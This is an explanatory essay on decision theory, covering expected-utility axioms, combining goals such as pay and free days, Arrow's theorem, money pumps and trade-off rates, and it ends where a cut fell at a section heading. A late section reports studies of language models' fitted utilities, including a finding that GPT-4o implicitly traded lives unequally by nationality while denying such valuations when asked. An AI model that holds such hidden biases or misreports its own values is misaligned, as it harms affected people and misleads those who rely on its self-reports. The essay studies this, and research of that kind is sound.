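# Combining several goals into one utility: common scales, trade-off weights and preferences over sequences

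## Preferences, gambles and what a utility number means

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it has preferences and cannot always be sure what its choices will bring. Many agents have several goals that conflict. For example, a person might be choosing among three jobs that differ only in yearly pay and free days. A bank offers 60 thousand and 10 days, a library offers 30 thousand and 40 days, and a school offers 45 thousand and 30 days. The person wants more of both, but whichever job they take, they give up some pay for free days or some free days for pay.

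The usual tool for such problems is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The agent can then compare jobs by their numbers and risky plans by their average numbers. This works only if the numbers mean something, and the standard account of what they mean starts from the agent's preferences among gambles.

### Outcomes, lotteries and expected values

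An outcome is a description of what happens that includes everything the agent cares about. A pair such as (45, 30) is enough for the job seeker only because nothing else about the jobs matters to them. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives a test, proposed by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. A person who also minds a long commute needs a third entry for the commute.

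An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it finds X at least as good as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y when it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, and it is indifferent between them when it weakly prefers each to the other. A Pareto improvement is a change that is better for at least one goal and worse for none. A rise in the school's pay from 45 to 50 thousand, with the same 30 free days, is a Pareto improvement. Moving from the library to the bank is not, because it adds 30 thousand in pay but takes away 30 free days.

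A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities that add to one. For example, if the job seeker turns down the bank in the hope of working at the school, the result might be a lottery with an even chance of the school job and an even chance of ending up in the library. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with probability one. The expression pL + (1 − p)M means the lottery that yields L with probability p and M otherwise. L and M may themselves be lotteries, in which case the agent multiplies the probabilities through to get a single lottery over outcomes.

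If each outcome has a number, the expected value of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The even chance of school or library has an expected pay of 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 30 = 37.5 thousand. Pascal, writing about gambling in 1654, held that a gambler should maximise the expected amount of money. Daniel Bernoulli disagreed in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells his example of a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and so has an expected value of 10,000. It may be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket, but not for a pauper. Bernoulli explained that each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many, so the agent should average the worth of the money instead of the amount.

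We can't get the numbers for worth from a ranking of the jobs alone. Suppose the person ranks the school first, the bank second and the library third. This ranking doesn't settle whether the bank job for certain is better than a coin toss between the school and the library, because it doesn't include how much better one job is than the next. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains this problem and takes the classical approach of starting with preferences over lotteries.

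### The four axioms

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries. Later writers usually state them as four axioms. L, M and N below stand for any lotteries.

Completeness requires that the agent weakly prefers L to M, or M to L, or both. A person comparing the bank job with the library job must prefer one or find them equally good. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes indifference from having no preference. Someone may be equally happy with an apple and a banana, yet be unable to compare justice with mercy. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness is easy to satisfy, since the agent must choose something. It is more demanding if a preference is a judgement about which option is better,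 because the agent may have made no such judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the hard example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to prefer one option or be indifferent in every such case.

Transitivity is the condition that an agent who weakly prefers L to M and M to N also weakly prefers L to N. For example, a person who likes the school at least as much as the bank, and the bank at least as much as the library, must like the school at least as much as the library. The best-known defence of this condition is the money pump, in which someone prefers the bank to the library, the school to the bank, and the library to the school. Starting with the library job, they trade it for the bank job, trade that for the school job, and then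 pay a small fee to get the library job back. Each trade fits their preferences, but they end up with the job they started with and less money.

The person could remove the cycle by insisting that "the library when the alternative was the school" is a different outcome from "the library when the alternative was the bank". Thoma describes the worry that any cycle might disappear if outcomes were described finely enough, in which case transitivity would rule out nothing. The philosopher John Broome answers that two outcomes should count as different only if a strict preference between them would not be irrational. Transitivity then still rules out some preferences, but applying it requires a prior view about which preferences are reasonable.

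Under the continuity axiom, if the agent weakly prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between pL + (1 − p)N and M. For example, at some chance of the school job, with the library job otherwise, the person finds the gamble exactly as good as the bank job for certain. People tend to resist continuity when one of the outcomes is terrible. Many say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, to gain ten dollars, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped. Continuity is also the axiom that makes a single number sufficient. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates Melvin Hausner's 1954 result that an agent satisfying the other three axioms but not continuity may need a list of numbers in order of priority.

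Independence requires that, for any p above zero, the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when it weakly prefers pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N. If the person prefers the school to the bank, they must also prefer "school on heads, library on tails" to "bank on heads, library on tails". Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest imagining that someone has already tossed the coin and is hiding the result. The person gets the library on tails either way, so their choice matters only if the coin landed heads. In that case they are choosing between the school and the bank, and they already prefer the school.

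Independence is nevertheless the axiom that thoughtful people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais published the standard example in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
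| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, since it would be painful to leave with nothing after passing up a certain $2,400. Many of the same people prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, where they may well get nothing anyway and the larger prize seems worth one more losing ticket. But the two lotteries in each pair have the same last column, and without that column lottery 1 is identical to lottery 3 and lottery 2 to lottery 4. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, because under expected utility, preferring lottery 2 to lottery 1 means that 0.34 u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and preferring lottery 3 to lottery 4 means the reverse. Some conclude that the common preferences are a mistake, others that independence is too strong a requirement. Anyone who holds the second view has grounds to resist arguments that rest on expected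 utility, including arguments about how to combine goals.

### The theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when

Σ L(x) u(x) ≥ Σ M(x) u(x),

where L(x) is the probability of outcome x in lottery L, M(x) is its probability in lottery M, and the sums run over all outcomes. In other words, the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. The function is unique up to its zero point and its unit. If u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does so in this way.

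The short half of the proof assumes that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some u. The agent's preferences are then complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. They satisfy independence because the contribution of N appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. They satisfy continuity because the expected value increases continuously from u(N) to u(L) as p rises, so it equals u(M) at some p. The other half constructs u from the preferences, using the probabilities at which the agent is indifferent between lotteries.

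Numbers of this kind form an expected-utility scale. A ranking scale carries less information because its numbers only put sure outcomes in order, so any other numbers that preserve the order represent the same ranking.

Bentham and Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure. Thoma points out that if rationality meant maximising one's own expected pleasure, it could never be rational to make oneself worse off to help someone else. Modern writers who still take utility to be psychologically real usually identify it with strength of desire, and a person can strongly desire another's happiness. Many decision theorists instead treat u as just a convenient summary of preferences. On that view, the school job has a high utility because of where the person ranks it among the other jobs and the gambles, rather than being ranked there because of its utility. The theorem is compatible with both readings.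 It takes the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage later showed, from stronger assumptions, how to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

### Zero points, units and the second goal

The ratio of two utilities has no meaning, because the zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the person's utilities are 2 for the library, 4 for the bank and 10 for the school. Multiplying each by 5 and adding 30 gives 40, 50 and 80, which represent exactly the same preferences. The bank's utility is twice the library's on the first scale but 1.25 times the library's on the second. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the Celsius zero is also arbitrary.

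Ratios of differences survive the change. On the first scale the step from bank to school is 6 and the step from library to bank is 2. On the second the steps are 30 and 10. The ratio is three to one both times, and it corresponds to something the person would do. Bowling and colleagues show the translation. To say that A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D is to write

u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)).

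Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + α turns this into an equation between two expected values. It holds exactly when the agent is indifferent between a lottery with a 1/(1 + α) chance of A and D otherwise, and a lottery with a 1/(1 + α) chance of B and C otherwise. If A is the school, B and C are both the bank, D is the library and α is 3, the first lottery is a one-in-four chance of the school with the library otherwise, and the second is the bank job for certain. So "three times as big a step" means that the person is indifferent between that gamble and the bank job.

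The free choice of zero and unit is harmless with one scale but becomes a serious problem with two. Suppose the person has one expected-utility scale for pay, with free days held fixed, and another for free days, with pay held fixed. One job scores 7 for pay and 4 for free days, and another scores 5 and 7. Adding the scores puts the second job ahead, 12 to 11. Doubling every score on the pay scale changes nothing about the person's preferences over pay, but it puts the first job ahead, 18 to 17. The ranking can reverse like this because the two scales don't measure amounts of the same thing.

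The same difficulty arises when comparing utilities between people. In the encyclopedia's example, two people rank three holidays identically and are indifferent between the same gambles on them, yet one may love the top-ranked holiday while the other finds it only the least bad of the three. Their preferences don't determine how one person's utility scale relates to the other's. Unlike two separate people, a single agent with two goals can compare whole jobs, taking pay and free days together, and use those comparisons to relate its two scales.

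Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent has already made those comparisons. Completeness applies to whole jobs, so a person who satisfies it has already settled whether they prefer the bank to the library, and at what odds a gamble between the two would be as good as the school's offer or worse. The function u then represents a compromise between pay and free days that the person reached in some other way. The theorem gives no method for working out how much a free day is worth to someone who is still unsure. As *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) observes, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* left open what the preferences over lotteries should be in any given setting.

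## Why ranking the options by each goal separately is not enough

Someone who can't say how much pay a free day is worth can usually still rank jobs by pay and rank them by free days. It would be convenient if those rankings were enough to choose a job. They aren't, and the problem is easiest to see with three goals. Suppose a job seeker wants high pay, many free days and a short commute, and has these offers:

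| | Pay (thousands) | Free days | Commute (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Job B | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Job C | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Ranked from best to worst, three jobs are in the order A, B, C by pay; B, C, A by free days; and C, A, B by commute. An obvious rule is to prefer whichever of two jobs is better on at least two of the three goals. By this rule, A is preferred to B (on pay and commute), B to C (on pay and free days), and C to A (on free days and commute). These preferences form a cycle, so they are not transitive, even though each separate ranking is. No utility function can represent them, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

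### May's experiment

The mathematician Kenneth May thought that people sometimes choose whichever option is better on more of the criteria. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May 1954), he drew on an experiment in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners. From best to worst, the partners were described as x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth. The students saw only two partners at a time and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them, or 27 percent, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. In each of those choices the winner is better on two of the three criteria, and May took this to be the students' reason.

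If the students had tossed coins, about a quarter of them would also have made circular choices, but half of those circles would have run in the opposite direction. All 17 ran in the direction that the majority rule predicts, so chance is a poor explanation. However, 45 students made transitive choices even though May had built the options to produce a circle.

The sociologist Arnold Rose argued in 1957 that most circular choices are careless. He asked 74 students to judge which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. He counted 341 circular patterns in the first test and 336 in the second. More than 90 percent of the first set did not recur, and those that did involved crimes that the students had ranked very close together. In a later experiment, reported in *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs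 of potential romantic partners. Four models of transitive preference all fitted the choices better than four models that allow circles. It seems that circles are not the normal pattern, but that some people fall into them when their goals conflict in certain ways and they have no settled view of how to weigh those goals.

### Arrow's theorem for the goals of one agent

Perhaps some cleverer rule than majority voting could turn the separate rankings into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can do this while meeting four modest conditions, if there are at least three options. Arrow was writing about a society that has to combine the preferences of its members. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that the mathematics is the same when the rankings come from several criteria used by one chooser. His example is a scientist who compares theories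 by accuracy, simplicity and scope, but a job seeker's goals fit just as well. For jobs, the conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: whatever the separate rankings are, the rule produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if one job is better than another on every goal, it ranks higher overall.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single goal such that a job that is better on that goal always ranks higher overall.
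- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two jobs depends only on how those two compare on each goal, and not on any other job.

Majority voting breaks the condition of unrestricted domain, since it gives no transitive ranking of the three offers above. A rule that awards points breaks independence. Suppose a job gets two points for coming first on a goal, one for second and none for last. A, B and C each have three points. If C's pay rises from 40 to 55 thousand, C moves ahead of B on pay, and the totals become 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. A now ranks above B instead of tying with it, although neither job has changed. Strict priority, in which pay decides and the other goals only break ties, makes pay a dictator but meets the other three conditions.

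Okasha explains a way out that the economist Amartya Sen found. Arrow's rule takes in only rankings, whereas Sen's takes in a utility function for each person, or here, each goal, so we can state exactly how much of the information in the numbers the rule may use. Arrow's result then needs a further condition, that the overall ranking stays the same under any order-preserving change to the numbers for each goal, even if the change differs between goals. This condition assumes both that the numbers for each goal only rank the options and that the numbers for different goals can't be compared.

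Replacing each goal's ranking with a separate expected-utility scale does not help if we keep the other assumptions. A change of unit on one scale can still reverse the order of the totals, as it did for the two jobs scored on pay and free days in the previous section. Under independence, we can't use a third job as a yardstick. So we know only that one job is better on pay and the other on free days, which we already knew from the rankings.

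If a one-unit increase in pay is worth as much to the agent as a one-unit increase in free days, the agent can add the two scores, and the sum satisfies all four of Arrow's conditions. A common scale adds information about how the goals compare, which separate rankings don't contain.

Okasha notes that rules satisfying the four conditions also exist when every scale has a true zero and no negative values, even if each scale keeps its own unit. For instance, the agent could multiply pay by free days instead of adding. For the three jobs in the previous section, this gives 1,350 for the school, 1,200 for the library and 600 for the bank. Stating pay in another currency would multiply all three numbers by the same factor, leaving their ranking unchanged. Multiplying still compares the goals, since it treats a 25 percent increase in free days as exactly making up for a 20 percent cut in pay.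 It also doesn't work for expected-utility scales, because their zero points are arbitrary.

The job seeker could multiply pay by the square of free days instead of by free days. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn saw a similar problem in choosing between theories. He held that scientists share criteria such as accuracy and simplicity but can reasonably weigh them differently, so there are many acceptable rules for choosing a theory and no neutral way to pick one. Arrow's theorem raises the worse possibility that no rule is acceptable. Okasha concludes that a scientist who avoids Arrow's problem by using richer information then faces Kuhn's problem of choosing among many acceptable rules. The job seeker likewise has many ways to combine pay with free days and still has to choose one.

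Some people dispute whether the theorem applies to criteria at all. One objection is that Kuhn's criteria can rank rival theories in only a few ways, so a rule need not cope with every conceivable set of rankings. This objection is weaker for jobs, because almost any combination of pay, free days and commute might turn up. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* accepts that the theorem poses a threat and proposes to avoid it by describing performance on every criterion in the same qualitative terms, which form a rough common scale. Boyer Kassem (2026) describes the continuing debate in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*.

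### What circular preferences cost

The job seeker might accept the circle, but it exposes them to the money pump described in the previous section. Under the majority rule, someone who holds job A will pay to swap it for C, because C is better on free days and commute. A already beats C on pay and still loses the vote, so the other party can charge any fee, say 5 thousand, without changing the result. Free swaps of C for B and B for A then bring the job seeker back to A.

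Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, makes the same point with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone with circular preferences can pay a penny in a series of trades that ends with the original slice. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the original slice would have been strictly better. The argument doesn't show which topping is best, since someone who sticks to any of the six strict orderings of three toppings will never pay to go round in a circle.

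A person who sees the whole series of trades coming can refuse the first one, though they then have to act against one of their own preferences. They might also redescribe the outcomes so that the circle disappears, as with the library job in the previous section. In *On expected utility* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers someone who pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. He notes that this person could claim to like it when fruit changes hands, and grants that it can be hard to tell someone's preferences from behaviour alone. But if the person doesn't care about fruit changing hands, the claim only saves them from being called irrational, and they are still three dollars poorer.

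### Trading at consistent rates

An agent without circular preferences has a ranking of its options. Yudkowsky uses a similar argument to try to derive something stronger than a ranking, a rate at which the agent trades one thing for another.

He imagines a hospital administrator called Robert with a budget of $100 million and many ways to spend it. A $100,000 dialysis machine would save three lives. A $1 million liver transplant for a boy called Johnny would save one. Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically would cost $10,000 and save 100 lives on average. Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, counts all lives equally, and does not care about money for its own sake.

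Suppose Robert pays for the transplant but not for the dialysis machine. Buying the machine instead would have saved two more lives and left $900,000 over. If he pays more per life for one option than another he turned down would have cost, he can usually save more lives by moving money between them. If he can't, then he took the options that cost less than some price per life, perhaps $500,000, and refused those that cost more. He behaves as if he had put a price on a life, although he only wanted to save as many lives as he could. The price reflects what each dollar could have done elsewhere in the hospital.

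This version of the argument relies on Robert having only one goal. Many people would think it reasonable to value a ten-year-old's life more than a seventy-year-old's, and then there is no single total for Robert to maximise. Yudkowsky shows with a simpler example that some consistency remains. Alice likes both apples and oranges, and she makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges | Worthwhile only if an orange is worth |
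|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 | |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | at least 4 apples |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | at most 2 apples |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | at most 3 apples |

She could have kept 8 apples and 1 orange by not trading, but she ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. This is a loss however much she likes oranges. No fixed value for an orange makes all three trades worthwhile, and that inconsistency allowed her to lose three apples and gain nothing.

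The argument also works with more kinds of fruit. If no set of relative values is consistent with all of Alice's trades, there is some way to rearrange the trades that leaves her with more of at least one fruit and no less of any other. This result is closely related to the theorem that Pareto-optimal policies maximise a weighted sum of the goals. If consistent relative values exist, we can express them all in one unit, such as apples. For example, if an orange is worth two apples, a plum half an apple and a strawberry a tenth of an apple, Alice should give four strawberries for a plum but should not give forty strawberries for an orange and an apple.

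Robert's choices between age groups work the same way. Suppose he moves money in one department so that it saves two children instead of eight old people. In another department he twice gives up saving one child to save two old people. Altogether he saves as many children as before but four fewer old people. Nobody has told him how to compare a child's life with an old person's, but whatever rate he chooses, he has to use it in both departments.

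### Lumpy options and changing rates

The claim about prices holds exactly only when the options are small compared with the budget. In Yudkowsky's example, a programme would save 100,000 lives for $200 million. That is a bargain at $2,000 per life, but Robert doesn't have the money. Similarly, if he has $4 million left, he has to pass over an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million, and he may then take one that saves 8 lives for $4 million. He has paid $500,000 per life after passing over lives at about $333,000 each, but he hasn't wasted anything, because he couldn't afford the first option.

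Even when the options are small, Robert's choices may not reveal a unique price. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between, then a price of $510,000 fits his choices as well as one of $590,000. He also doesn't need to have a number in mind. He may find it distasteful to put a price on a life, and just rearrange the budget until he can't find a way to save anyone else.

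A more important limit is that "consistent" trade-offs don't require a fixed exchange rate. Carlsmith imagines two booths where people trade apples and oranges. Someone who treats an apple as worth two oranges at the first booth and five at the second might sell an apple for three oranges at the first, then buy one for four at the second, and lose an orange. So an agent should have the same exchange rate at both booths when its holdings are the same. But Carlsmith points out that the rate can change with how much of each fruit the agent already has without risking such a loss, and he thinks Yudkowsky could have been clearer about this.

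For example, suppose Alice ranks baskets of fruit by multiplying the number of apples by the number of oranges. With 8 apples and 1 orange, she would give up to 4 apples for a second orange, since 4 × 2 is also 8. With 4 of each, she would give at most 0.8 of an apple for another orange, because 3.2 × 5 = 4 × 4. Although her exchange rate changes, nobody can exploit her, because every trade she accepts increases the product or leaves it unchanged, so no series of such trades could take her from 8 apples and 1 orange to 5 apples and 1 orange.

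This means that knowing an agent's rate in one position doesn't tell us its rate in another. Carlsmith says it takes a further step to get from consistent rates on the margin to a well-behaved utility function over everything. Knowing the rate in every position could tell us how the agent ranks baskets it is certain to get, but not its expected-utility scale, which determines how it chooses between gambles. Suppose Ben ranks baskets by the logarithm of the same product. He puts all baskets in the same order as Alice and has the same exchange rates everywhere. Both are offered a choice between 4 apples and 4 oranges for certain, and a gamble with an even chance of 1 of each or 6 of each. If Alice's product is her expected-utility scale, the gamble is worth (1 + 36)/2 = 18.5 to her and the sure basket 16, so she takes the gamble. If Ben's logarithm is his, the gamble is worth about 1.8 to him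 and the sure basket about 2.8, so he refuses it.

### Do real agents trade at one price?

Many people object to the question Robert faces. Yudkowsky took him from an experiment that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000 as *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They told subjects about an administrator who could spend $1 million on Johnny's transplant or on things like better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. By Yudkowsky's account, most subjects were angry that Robert would even consider the question. Tetlock and colleagues called such choices taboo trade-offs, because they weigh something people regard as sacred against money. As Yudkowsky says, the equipment presumably saves lives too, so refusing to think about the price doesn't remove the trade-off. The anger shows that people dislike making such comparisons openly, but it doesn't show how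 consistently they would spend a hospital's budget.

The evidence on spending is better. Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected estimates for 587 life-saving measures in the United States in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995). Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $42,000 per life-year overall, but $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for toxin control. In 1996 Tengs and John Graham looked at 185 measures that together cost about $21 billion a year and prevented about 57,000 early deaths. They estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective of these measures could have prevented about 60,000 more.

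The United States isn't a single agent with one budget, so it may not be making Robert's mistake on a larger scale. Hospitals and environmental regulators answer to different people, and no administrator could simply move money from one to the other. Some of the expensive measures may also serve other goals, such as protecting wildlife from toxins. The figures show that society as a whole could save more lives for the same money, but not that any one decision-maker was inconsistent.

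Researchers have recently tried to measure the exchange rates of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models many choices between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers. To compare quantities of different goods, they fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X,

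where N is the number of units of good X, and a_X and b_X are constants for that good. They then worked out how many units of one good have the same utility as a given number of units of another. By this method GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's.

These rates may not describe anything stable. When other researchers let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it consistently treated lives as equal regardless of nationality. Mazeika has said that the rates move much closer to one when models reason before answering. So at least part of the measured gap seems to come from forcing models to choose quickly between two options.

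The context of a choice also affects the trade-offs a model makes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five contexts, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. They set the zero of the utility scale at "no change", so that ratios of utilities were meaningful, and compared those ratios across contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate at which models traded money for human lives varied by a factor of 1.89. The ranking of all 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. A model's exchange rates can therefore vary even when its ranking is stable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer trade-offs from its choices.

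*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred from models' choices how much they would pay for features such as a view. Changing the currency made less difference here, as the estimates were broadly similar whether prices were in Hong Kong or US dollars. This is a weaker test, since it changes only the units of the price.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that utilities fitted to seven models' pairwise choices did not predict how hard the models would work for an outcome. The utilities did predict about 94 percent of the choices held back from the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and told them that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if their work was the best. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2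 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons.

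## Calibrating a scale so that averages over chance make sense

Alice and Ben rank baskets of fruit in the same order but choose differently between gambles, so knowing an agent's ranking is not enough to predict its choices under uncertainty. We can see why by looking at pay alone. Suppose the job seeker is comparing jobs that all have 30 free days and pay 30, 45 or 60 thousand. They want more pay, and we score the jobs in two ways:

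| | Pay of 30 | Pay of 45 | Pay of 60 | Average for an even gamble on 30 or 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 0 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| Scale B | 0 | 36 | 100 | 50 |

Both scales put the jobs in the right order. But on scale A a sure 45 beats the gamble by 60 to 50, and on scale B it loses by 36 to 50. If we know only that the person wants more pay, we have no reason to prefer one scale, so we can't use the averages to decide whether the person should gamble.

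### The standard gamble

To get utilities that we can meaningfully average, we have to find out how the person chooses between gambles. The usual method is the standard gamble. We assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

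To find the utility of the job that pays 45, we might start by offering to swap it for a gamble with a 50 percent chance of 60, and 30 otherwise. The person keeps the 45, but takes the gamble when we raise the chance to 90 percent. We try some chances in between and find that the person is indifferent at 70 percent, so the utility of 45 is 0.7. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a probability exists. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build a utility function for four outcomes this way.

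Averaging now works because we can reduce any lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. For example, a lottery might offer a 50 percent chance of 45, a 20 percent chance of 60 and a 30 percent chance of 30. The person finds 45 exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of 60 and otherwise 30, so by the independence axiom we can replace the 45 with that gamble. The only outcomes are then 60 and 30, and the chance of 60 is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. The person also prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one, a condition that *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) lists as a separate axiom. A sure 45 is as good as a 70 percent chance of 60, so the person prefers it to this lottery.

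The numbers depend on which outcomes we chose as best and worst. Suppose a job paying 90 becomes available, and the person finds 60 for certain as good as an 80 percent chance of 90 and a 20 percent chance of 30. If we give 90 a utility of 1 and keep 30 at 0, then 60 has a utility of 0.8 and 45 has 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Only the unit has changed, so the person's choices between gambles stay the same.

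We have also calibrated pay only for jobs with 30 free days. Someone with 10 free days might gamble differently over pay. Putting pay and free days on one scale requires further gambles that involve both goals.

### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

The person might insist on a 70 percent chance because the first 15 thousand would do them more than twice as much good as the next 15, or because they care equally about every thousand but dislike taking risks. In 1954 the economist Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two ideas of utility. Earlier economists had thought of it as an amount of satisfaction, which people could compare by introspection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers represent choices between gambles, and these need not agree with the amounts of satisfaction.

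Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble yields four oranges on average, so by the usual definition this person is risk averse. But suppose they feel that going from no oranges to three is as big an improvement as going from three to eight. Then the diminishing value of oranges fully explains their indifference, which is what we would expect from someone who doesn't mind risk.

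Whether settling for three oranges shows a dislike of risk depends on how many oranges the person feels to be halfway in value between none and eight. If every orange is worth the same to them, halfway is four, and settling for three does show a dislike of risk. If halfway is two, they like risk, because they would turn down two and a half oranges for the gamble even though they feel that two and a half is more than halfway to eight.

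Dyer and Sarin put this into a formula. Let u(x) be the utility of x oranges from the standard gamble, and v(x) their value in terms of strength of preference. The usual measure of risk aversion is r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), which is larger the more sharply u bends. The same measure for v is m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x), and it says how fast extra oranges lose value. The two are related by

r(x) = m(x) + v′(x) r_v,

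where r_v is the usual measure applied to u as a function of v instead of x. The term m(x) is the part of risk aversion that comes from diminishing value, and the other term is the part that comes from the person's attitude to risk.

The function v is hard to measure. A person's choices between gambles reveal only u. We could find out how much money the person would pay for each improvement, but this brings in money as a second goal, and it works only if the value of extra oranges doesn't depend on how much money the person has. We could also ask them to compare the improvements, but no choice they make could confirm their answers. When experimenters estimated both functions in 29 cases, the two matched in only three.

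The economist John Harsanyi thought that u and v should match, because preferences between gambles should depend only on how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. He also used expected-utility scales to argue for utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. According to *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016), Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept that Harsanyi may have shown overall good to be a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but object that he did nothing to connect those utilities with well-being.

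The objection is strong because there are other ways to represent the same preferences. Suppose we square the job seeker's utilities for 30, 45 and 60, which gives 0, 0.49 and 1. To score a lottery, we take the square roots of these numbers, average them, and square the result. This ranks every lottery exactly as before. But the step from 30 to 45 is now slightly smaller than the step from 45 to 60, whereas before it was more than twice as large. Plain averaging is simpler, but that doesn't show that the original numbers measure how good the jobs are for the person.

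In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it rescues Harsanyi. Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity, so there was no independent fact that the utilities could fail to match. If she is right, we can use the expected-utility scale to make the word precise.

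An agent that only chooses between lotteries can ignore this dispute, since u is all it needs. The dispute matters when people treat the axioms as a reason to maximise the average of some quantity they already care about. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) gives the example of saving lives. Even if each life saved adds the same amount of value, the axioms only require an agent to maximise the average of some increasing function of the number saved. If that function is the square root, the agent would save 40 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 100 or none, although the gamble saves 50 on average.

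Diminishing value is also a poor explanation of how people respond to small risks. Thoma describes a result by Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler about people who turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. If someone would do this at any level of wealth, and only because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, then the value of an extra dollar must fall by about 9 percent for every $21 they gain. This compounds so quickly that they would also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning any amount, however large. Many people turn down small bets, but hardly anyone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $1 billion.

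### Averaging first or combining first

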